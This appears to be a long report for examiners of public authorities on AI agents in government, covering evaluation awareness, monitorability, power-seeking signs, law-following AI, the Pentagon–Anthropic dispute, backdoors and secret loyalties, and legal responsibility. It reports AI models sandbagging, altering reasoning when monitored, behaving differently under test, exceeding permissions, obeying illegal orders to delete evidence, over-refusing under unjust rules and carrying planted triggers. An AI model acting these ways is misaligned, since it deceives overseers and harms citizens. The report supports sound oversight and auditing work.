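An authority will usually see a supplier's test results before it sees the agent at work. Those results are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. In an AISI test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

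A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models for signs that test awareness had shaped an actual choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

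Some models behave better when they are observed, but the direction of the effect is uncertain. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which ten language models, mostly small or older ones, faced everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. Each model was told either that someone might be monitoring it or that nobody was. The average difference in how often it followed the rule ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Each rule required the model to set aside a particular value, such as sympathy. Because the wording differed from value to value, the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

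OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a result in the opposite direction. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be because a model can treat an artificial obstacle as part of the exercise. Even so, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. An authority can therefore use such tests to compare two products, but it should be cautious about expecting a supplier's percentage to hold in its own office.

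A model could also hide an ability. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. The risk report presents this as a reason for caution about test results.

Reading a model's written reasoning used to offer a partial way around these problems, but it is becoming less reliable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. These figures do not show how often a model would alter its reasoning without being instructed to. But Financial Express adds that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring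 it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds a similar decline in several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

A more ordinary problem is that a small number of tests can miss rare breaches. If a supplier runs 300 tests and the agent never exceeds its permissions, the true breach rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the council's agent would commit 2,000 breaches a year if it carried out 200,000 tasks. This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as it did in the tests. An examiner should ask how many tests the supplier ran, how closely they resembled the authority's own work, and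 whether anyone has compared the results with the agent's conduct in real use.

### Which government systems could seek power

Most AI systems in public administration cannot seek power, because they have no way to act on their own. A model that scores tax returns receives data, calculates a number and stops. It may be unfair or inaccurate, and officials may rely on it too much, but it cannot open an account or delay its own replacement. Retraining may strengthen its influence through the kind of feedback loop suspected in the Dutch childcare case, but this happens because people choose the data and act on the scores.

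| System | What it can do without an official | Could it seek power? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit calculator or risk score | Return a result | No |
| Language model that drafts letters or summaries | Produce text for an official to read | Only by influencing the reader |
| Agent that can read one database | Choose which records to open | To a limited extent |
| Agent with several accounts, payment rights or access to officials' mail | Change records, spend money or write to people | Yes |

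The examiner should classify a system by the access it actually has, since a supplier may sell a simple chatbot and an agent with payment rights under the same name. A risk-scoring system also moves down the table if the authority connects it to an agent that can act on its scores. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

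Each kind of access gives an agent different opportunities to seek power. An agent with an administrator's account may be able to create further accounts or widen its own permissions. Payment rights might let it buy computing capacity or outside services that nobody approved. With access to officials' mail, it could ask the IT department for wider permissions in an official's name, or read about plans to replace it before anyone had told it of them.

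For this part of the examination, limits like those promised for the US tax authority's agents matter more than the agents' job descriptions. The examiner should confirm that the technical settings enforce those limits.

### Signs that an agent has gone beyond its role

OpenAI's tests look for agents that bypass restrictions, mislead users, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. In a public authority, the following would count as acting beyond the assigned role:

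- The agent uses an account, password or file that its task does not cover.
- It keeps access after the task has ended, for example by leaving a scheduled job running.
- It creates new accounts or starts other agents without permission, or gets another agent to do what it may not do itself.
- It changes or disables logs, alerts or its own limits.
- It delays or works around an order to stop, or interferes with its replacement.
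- It gives reviewers false or incomplete information that makes its continued use more likely.
- It contacts officials to obtain more authority for itself without disclosing that purpose.

A wrong decision on a housing claim does not belong on this list, however serious it is for the claimant. An open request for more access does not belong on it either, if the agent waits for an answer. An agent that follows an official's unlawful order raises a separate problem, one more of obedience than of power-seeking.

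An item on the list can have an innocent explanation. The IT department may have granted the agent too much access by mistake, or an outsider may have planted instructions in a document it read. The examiner can narrow the possibilities by checking whether the task needed the extra access, whether the agent's instructions clearly excluded it, and whether the agent concealed what it had done. The technical team can then repeat the task in a copy of the system, with the limits spelled out. If the behaviour disappears, as it largely did with Astra, unclear instructions probably contributed to it. If it persists, the authority should withdraw the access while it investigates.

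The reason an agent acted as it did matters for preventing a repeat, but much less for deciding whether the act was lawful. If the agent read a claimant's tax records without authorisation, the public authority has to answer for that access whether the cause was a vague instruction, a configuration error or the model's training.

There appears to be no documented case of an agent seeking power while a public authority was using it for casework. The closest is the AISI incident, in which a government body's own agents acted against outsiders, but they were taking a hacking test, not handling citizens' affairs. Engadget also mentions incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked into or meddled with US government websites, but the public authorities were the targets and had not deployed the agents.

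The absence of cases is only weak evidence of safety. Authorities began using agents recently, and a breach can go unnoticed if nobody reads the logs. If an agent can make payments or send letters, reading the logs afterwards may also be too late. After the incidents of summer 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that detecting such behaviour after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight. An authority that reports no incidents should therefore be able to say who was watching the agent and whether that person could have stopped it in time.

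## Asking whom the system obeys, and whether it would break the law for them

An agent that never exceeds its permissions and follows the exact orders of the person in charge can pass every test for power-seeking and still be dangerous. It gains no power for itself, but it lets that person do things that used to require the cooperation of many officials, some of whom might have refused.

### What an unlawful order has to get past

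Today, a president who wants the tax authority to audit an opposition party's donors needs a senior official to pass the order on, analysts to find the files, and inspectors to open the cases. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes four existing obstacles to such an order that AI agents could remove.

Some of the officials may refuse because they have their own political and moral views. American law also protects civil servants who decline to break the law, and a later government may prosecute those who go along. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect developers to train it to obey unless the law requires otherwise.

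An official might also tell a journalist or a legislator. That is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden disclosed. Developers will build government AI agents to keep secrets, which gives officials a reason to use them for the most controversial work.

Human staff also work slowly enough for courts to step in. If inspectors need three months to open 5,000 audits, a donor who hears about the first ones can ask a judge to stop the rest. AI agents might open all 5,000 overnight. The donors could only seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get, especially against the federal government.

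People can usually find out whether someone is a federal officer, but an AI agent acting online can conceal whom it works for. If a government's agent hacked a rival politician, it might be impossible to trace the attack to the government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that agents at the tax authority could single out political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision to do so. The people audited would need such a record to show that the audits violated their right to free speech.

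These are predictions based on incentives. Neither article cites a case in which an agent carried out an unlawful order that human staff would have refused.

### A president's preferences in every office

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies the same reasoning to lawful control. One president cannot supervise nearly three million employees in about 400 agencies. Even the most diligent president can follow only perhaps 20 or 30 issues, and career staff decide the rest. They may delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it.

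Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit by acting as the president's "cognitive proxy". The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it to check for agreement with the president's views. The model could also supply a presidential opinion on matters the president had never considered, such as a wetlands permit or a label for organic food. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct it.

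The nearest real example is much more modest. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to assess whether employees' work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that similar software could search all staff messages for signs of dissent.

Such a proxy would be legally weak. If a model infers that the president would reject a wetlands permit, it is unclear whether anyone with the power to decide has made a decision, which is the problem the Australian judges faced in *Pintarich*. The statute may also require an official to weigh the environmental facts, and a prediction of the president's opinion does not meet that requirement.

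Rozenshtein also expects AI to change how harsh the law is. Legislatures often set severe penalties on the assumption that officials will pursue only serious cases. If a system flagged every visitor who had overstayed a visa, and officers acted on every flag, the law would become far more severe without any amendment.

### The case for a responsive civil service

Voters can remove a president but not a career official. If they elect a government that promised faster permits and its staff deliberately work slowly, the election has changed less than it should have. Rozenshtein presents a version of this argument based on the Supreme Court's reasoning that the president should control the agencies because the whole nation elects the president. On that reasoning, software that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be a triumph of democracy. Rozenshtein finds this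 conclusion absurd and suggests that friction within the bureaucracy protects people from tyranny.

But officials can also break the law by resisting. If a legislature widens eligibility for a disability benefit and an office that dislikes the change keeps refusing people who now qualify, its staff breach the principle of legality just as a minister would by ordering them to ignore the statute. Officials also do not reliably resist when they should, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

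An agent that carried out lawful orders promptly and refused unlawful ones would therefore be better than a civil service that resists whatever it dislikes. But it would also remove a useful delay, because courts and legislatures often need time to find out whether an order is lawful. An authority could keep that delay for irreversible actions, for instance by requiring a waiting period.

### AI henchmen and law-following AI

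*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) is the best-developed proposal for such an agent. It contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to the person it works for and treats the law only as a source of possible penalties. A henchman often obeys the law, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. But it breaks the law whenever the benefit to that person outweighs the risk of getting caught.

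Such an agent could be more useful to a criminal than a human accomplice. It would not testify in return for a shorter sentence, and its owner could erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from the person who benefits, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

A law-following AI is also loyal, but it refuses to break the law when its user orders it to. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read statutes in ordinary language, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. They also argue that future agents could look up new cases and consult lawyers when unsure. Because the law currently imposes duties only on persons, they propose treating AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties but no rights.

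They use the example of a prison to show why penalties after the event are not enough. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a person. The medical staff would not be liable because the agent had deceived them, and in some states the government itself is immune.

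O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure exactly which laws an agent should have to follow, but they give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. This core looks too small for public administration. An agent that refuses a disability benefit to someone with enough points to qualify breaks the regulations but commits no crime. An authority would have to add at least the statute that grants the power being used and the rules on fair procedure.

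An agent that stopped at every legal doubt would be useless, so O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting it take some legal risk, though they do not say how much. A sensible threshold would depend on how serious the harm could be and whether it could be reversed. An agent might send a reminder letter despite a one-in-ten chance that doing so is unlawful, but it should not freeze a bank account at the same odds.

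To enforce all this, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress attach a condition to agencies' funding for AI agents. Before deploying an agent, the government would have to prove, using a specified evaluation method, that it follows the law. The requirement would cover the most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, but probably not harmless work such as designing leaflets for national parks.

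The condition is only as reliable as the evaluation used to check it. An evaluation may miss an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching, or one that contains a secret phrase that switches off its limits. Rozenshtein mentions law-following AI as one possible remedy, but doubts that anyone yet knows how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

### Whether models refuse unlawful orders

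No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI systems obey unlawful orders from a public official. The closest evidence comes from simulated companies. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive told AI agents to help cover up crimes, for example by deleting incriminating messages. Each model was tested ten times.

| Model | Runs in which it followed the illegal order |
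|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Z.ai GLM 4.7 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 of 10 |
| Grok-4 | 5 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 each |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 each |

Ten runs are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that refuses all ten times could still obey up to 26 per cent of such orders, at 95 per cent confidence. Developers have also replaced most of these models since, so the table is more useful as evidence that models differ than as a guide to what to buy.

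Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused and also tried to warn other employees or the authorities. In government, such warnings would partly replace human whistleblowers, but an agent that misunderstood an order could also send confidential files to outsiders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether agents could report automatically to Congress in appropriate cases. A government body could similarly give its agents one approved channel, such as an inspector general, and block all others.

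*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) studied less dramatic lawbreaking by running twelve models as purchasing chatbots for companies and varying how their instructions described a legal rule. Under identical conditions, the most and least compliant models differed by 46 percentage points. Some models treated the rule as binding however it was worded, while others broke it more readily when the penalty was low or the wording did not sound like a command.

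Stating the penalty could even make matters worse, because the models then treated the obligation as a calculation, which favoured breaking the rule. An AI henchman would reason the same way, although nobody had designed these models as henchmen. Benchmark scores and developers' accounts of their training did not predict which models would comply. An authority therefore has to test each model on the authority's own rules, and should not assume that writing a rule into the agent's instructions is enough.

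*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests also testing whether an agent asks if a proposed action is legal, and whether it notices the facts on which the answer depends. Such tests have to fit the country's law. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) drew 5,747 illicit instructions from Chinese and American law, but these represent requests from ordinary users. A test set for public authorities would need illegal orders, such as selecting tax files by party membership or ignoring a court ruling. It should also include lawful orders that sound harsh, because an agent that refuses those obstructs the elected government.

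### When the law is disputed

Cases in which lawyers disagree are harder. Suppose HMRC had told an agent in 2018 to issue late-filing penalties under section 100, after the tribunal in *Khan* had reserved them for human officers but before Parliament retrospectively validated the automated ones. An agent that refused would have been following the tribunal's decision, even though Parliament would later have made most of the penalties lawful.

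Letting the agent settle such questions would give great influence to one model's reading of the law, and to the developer that trained it. The authority's own lawyers could settle them instead, but their advice might be biased. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise this worry about the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law. If agents accepted every opinion from that office, a president could get them to act illegally by finding one lawyer willing to call the action legal. The president also has some authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that courts might see requiring agents to follow the law as an intrusion on that authority, though they think there are good arguments against that view.

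A workable compromise would be for the agent to refuse orders that clearly break a statute or court ruling, and to refer doubtful ones to a named official. The official would have to sign a written interpretation of the law before the agent went ahead. An official could still sign a false interpretation, but there would be a record of who signed it.

Agents can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) finds that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In a benefits office, such a model might insist on a form that internal guidance requires but the regulations do not. Tests should therefore include internal rules that conflict with the law.

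If a superior and a court disagree, the court's order prevails unless a higher court suspends or overturns it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether AI agents could comply with court orders automatically. This seems feasible for an order to stop a particular operation, provided the authority can verify that the order is genuine. Otherwise, a forged order could halt pension payments. An order to fairly reconsider a group of claims is too open-ended to follow automatically, so a person would have to decide what it requires.

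### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A model that refuses an order may also be applying limits chosen by the company that made it. In the United States, such limits have led to a major dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in mass surveillance.

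On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He threatened to exclude the company as a supply chain risk or to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

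Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March, but in April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other one, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin set aside the first designation. The statute behind it concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. A day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official who was still negotiating with Anthropic wrote "we are very close here", which did not suggest a fear of sabotage. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

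On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the statute in that case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model not to perform certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. He found no violation of free speech, because the exclusion resulted from the contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, and warned that the government could otherwise exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions it dislikes.

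The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. An agent managing software contracts that autumn would therefore have needed to know the legal basis for any order to remove Claude.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

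The two courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivery. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's influence over the model through training before delivery and on the possibility of updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also cited tasks that the model had refused, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems. An examiner should ask whether each of a supplier's limits is in the contract, the training or a filter, because an authority can read a contract but may discover limits in the training or a filter only when the system refuses a task.

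Thayer (2026) argues against the company in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, Thayer writes, but it creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital product. This concern is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. But the Pentagon knew about these two limits in advance and could buy elsewhere, so they gave the company less power than a restriction hidden in the model would have.

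Law-following AI would give the developer less power than Anthropic claimed, because the agent would carry out surveillance that the law permits. It would give the government less power than the Pentagon demanded, because "all lawful uses" leaves the user to judge what is lawful. Under Katsas's reasoning, even a supplier that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders might count as manipulating it, at least if the Pentagon disagreed about the law. A statute requiring such training would largely remove that risk, because Congress would then be setting the limit.

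### Secret loyalties and who tests for them

The dispute also shows how much pressure a government can put on an AI developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* considers what might happen if a developer secretly yielded to such pressure. It distinguishes three kinds of hidden objective: a general ideological bias, a backdoor that makes a model act differently when a particular trigger appears, and a secret loyalty, which makes a model promote one person's or organisation's interests whenever it can. A model with a secret loyalty might overlook intelligence that incriminates the person it favours.

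Experiments show that hidden behaviour is possible and hard to find. In 2024 researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data found the goal, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

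The US executive branch has good reason to check AI models for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to check them for loyalty to itself. All the government bodies now able to evaluate the most advanced models belong to it. It also awards contracts, grants export licences for chips and enforces competition law, so a developer might adjust a model to please the government without being asked. The Foundation compares this with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Two lower courts found that pressure probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

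The Foundation gives no example of a government model with a secret loyalty, so its argument rests on these incentives and on the difficulty of detection. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body. Developers might welcome this, because they could tell an official who wanted a backdoor that the evaluator would find it. The evaluator could still be timid when the president's party controls Congress, and the auditing experiment suggests that it would need the weights and training data to find anything. Where there is no such evaluator, an authority can require the same access for independent auditors in its purchasing contract, before it chooses a supplier and loses most of its bargaining power.

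## Deciding who is responsible when an AI system was involved

Suppose the department in England refuses a disability benefit after an AI system left the claimant's pain out of a summary of her medical file. People who ask who is responsible may want to know what caused the refusal, whether the software acted for reasons of its own, or whom to blame. The claimant mostly wants to know who has to answer for the refusal in law and put it right. Much of the dispute about AI and responsibility comes from treating these questions as one.

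### Cause, reasons, blame and legal answerability

Causing a result does not by itself make software an agent. The faulty summary caused the refusal if the officer would have granted the benefit after reading an accurate one, but a misfiled letter can cause a refusal in the same way.

Most philosophers start from an account of acting for reasons that goes back to Donald Davidson, in which people act for a reason when a belief and a desire together cause and explain what they do. For example, an officer telephones a hospital because she wants the date of an operation and believes the hospital has it. Whether software can act for reasons depends on what counts as a belief. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behaviour. By that standard, an AI agent that fails to find a document in one database and tries another has something like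 a reason for its second search. Philosophers who think belief requires consciousness, or a grasp of what words mean, would disagree.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders used a less demanding definition of an agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They counted a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. They proposed correcting, disconnecting or deleting such a system if it does harm, but not blaming it.

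Most accounts of blame require that people had control over what they did and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), add that the process behind an act must respond to reasons, including moral ones, and that the person must have come to see that process as their own. Language models partly meet the requirement to respond to reasons, since some refuse unlawful orders and explain why. But they respond erratically, as the purchasing experiments by Okamoto and colleagues showed.

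Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, emphasise a different condition, responsiveness to penalty. Civil servants who break the rules can lose a promotion or their freedom, and they care partly because they can suffer, whereas software has nothing comparable to lose.

An authority could not base a system of discipline on how AI models react to threatened penalties. Developers do train models with rewards and penalties, and GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests to avoid losing capabilities, which looks like a response to a threatened consequence. But the model responded by hiding what it could do, and Okamoto and colleagues found that stating a penalty could make models less compliant.

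An entity can be legally answerable without having a mind. A court can order a city council to pay, for example. A legislature could give software a similar status, though no country appears to have done so. Current AI agents can cause results and, on the more generous accounts, act for reasons, but they are poor candidates for blame and the law does not hold them answerable.

### The indifferent official

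The political theorist Bernardo Zacka studied street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal with the public in person, and described three attitudes they tend to slip into. Some become indifferent and just process cases, some see their job as catching cheats, and others devote themselves to helping the people in front of them. According to Schmitz and Bryson, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2023 that AI systems most resemble the indifferent official.

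Indifference sometimes improves an official's work. For example, the Dutch official who thought any student with a car could pay for their own education would have done better to care less. But a manager can reprimand an indifferent official, who may then start to pay attention, and it makes sense to blame the official for not paying attention earlier.

Zacka also argues that an office works well because its staff differ. A lenient officer balances a suspicious one, and somebody may question a bad instruction. Vredenburgh worries that AI systems with the same disposition in every office would remove this variety. Schmitz and Bryson think the danger is that an authority ends up with fewer people, who have less freedom to act and less knowledge of the institution. They find it misleading to picture AI systems as a group of identical new colleagues. They also suspect that "indifferent" may be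 too kind a word for AI systems, since a system may favour the interests of the company that provides it.

### Harm that nobody chose

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that if software cannot take the blame, perhaps nobody can. Normally a manufacturer answers for a machine's defects and an operator for misusing it, because each had some control over what happened. A machine that keeps learning in use weakens that control, since neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame them, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

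Suppose a fraud model learns that frequent changes of address are associated with false claims, and it flags a woman who has moved between shelters to escape a violent partner. No engineer wrote that rule, and the officer sees only a score. Matthias would say nobody had enough control to deserve blame. His argument is weaker for the many government systems that engineers train once and leave unchanged, because the authority can test the exact version it uses.

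Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that Matthias's gap is only one of several:

- A culpability gap exists when harm occurs but nobody meets the conditions for blame.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain their own conduct to others. The officer, for instance, can say only that the system flagged the claim.
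- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public institution.
- An active responsibility gap exists when designers, managers or users do not know, or do not care, what they should do to prevent harm.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also blame these gaps in responsibility on causes older than machine learning, such as complicated organisations. They propose designing the software and the organisation together. The system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person should both understand it and accept responsibility for what it does.

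The public accountability gap matters most for the woman in the shelter, because she needs an explanation she can dispute. The authority can owe her one even if nobody is culpable.

### Choosing the risk and designing the sink

One reply to Matthias is that people can be to blame for taking a risk even if they don't know exactly how it will turn out. In the earlier example of 40,000 claims, the manager who approved the tool could not have named the innocent people it would flag. But a simple test would have shown that most flags would be wrong. If the manager still allowed officers to refuse claims based on a flag, the harm was predictable.

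Another reply is that people create responsibility gaps through their own decisions. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. Schmitz and Bryson apply a similar argument to government. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost between an AI system and the organisation around it, and they attribute these to design decisions about both. Believing that AI is bound to be opaque can even cause the problem, because an authority that doesn't expect records will buy a system without them.

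They propose three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy:

1. Clear and just lines of accountability run between people.
2. Staff who work with the system can verify that it is functioning correctly.
3. The system does not reduce the bureaucracy's capacity to carry out legislation faithfully or to provide long-term stability.

These replies work for most of the gaps that an examiner will meet. If logs were not kept or thresholds were not tested, somebody made that choice. The third condition is harder to apply because its two aims can conflict, as Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge. A system that carries out new laws faster may also leave the civil service less able to resist sudden extremes of policy.

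AI systems, like bridges and medicines, will also cause some harm for which nobody deserves blame, such as harm from a rare fault that careful testing did not reveal. Matthias is probably right that such cases exist, but they do not excuse an authority for the much larger number of faults it could have found.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

A clear line of accountability can still lead to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control, and this protects the system and its makers.

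One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators still received much of the blame.

The benefits officers with 18 minutes for a file that needs 45 are in a similar position. Their names are on the refusals they sign, while the people who set the threshold and the workload may not appear in the record at all. Automation bias makes this worse, because the arrangement encourages the mistake for which the officer is then blamed. Before criticising an officer, an examiner should check whether she had the evidence, the time to read it, and real freedom to disagree with the system. If she lacked any of these, responsibility more likely lies with the person who designed her job.

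This is also why Schmitz and Bryson's second condition matters. Giving an officer responsibility for a system she has no way to check makes her a scapegoat.

### Why public law often needs no culprit

A court or tribunal can usually correct a public decision without deciding who was at fault. It asks whether the decision was lawful or, in a full appeal, whether it was correct. In the benefit case, the tribunal can replace the refusal with an award even if the officer, the supplier and the engineers all acted reasonably. The department is responsible for the decision because the law gave its minister the power to make it, and because the department has the money and files needed to correct the mistake.

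This rule spares people who are refused a benefit from having to prove which engineer's choice led to the refusal, which few could do. It also means that an authority gains nothing by showing that its software was unpredictable. The US government challenged this point in a case about humanities grants and lost.

### The humanities grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities in 1965 to support scholarship, museums and public programmes. Its chairperson awards grants with the advice of a council that includes 26 private citizens. In early April 2025, recipients of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, received notices that their funding had ended. McMahon (2026), the judge who heard their case, explained how this happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

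Executive orders had required agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "gender ideology" and environmental justice. The endowment's staff rated the grants made under Biden by how closely they related to these subjects. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants.

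Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unrelated. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from a spreadsheet with a standard prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to respond factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and adding an explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

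ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a scholarly edition of Roman laws and the preservation of old Boston Pops broadcasts. It also answered yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but no for a programme for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspected that the model had inferred what Fox wanted and gave reasons to match. Nobody tested this, and the words "at all" alone may explain many of the answers.

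The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare the projects whose stated reasons showed no connection to DEI, but wrote in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the notices from an account outside the endowment, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the government argued in court that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. Judge McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared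 the defence to that of a lawyer who blames a chatbot for invented citations in a brief.

A model's unpredictability therefore does not stop a government from being legally answerable for using it. Fox had no idea how the model would interpret his question, but the government was still answerable because its own people had chosen to ask the question and act on the replies.

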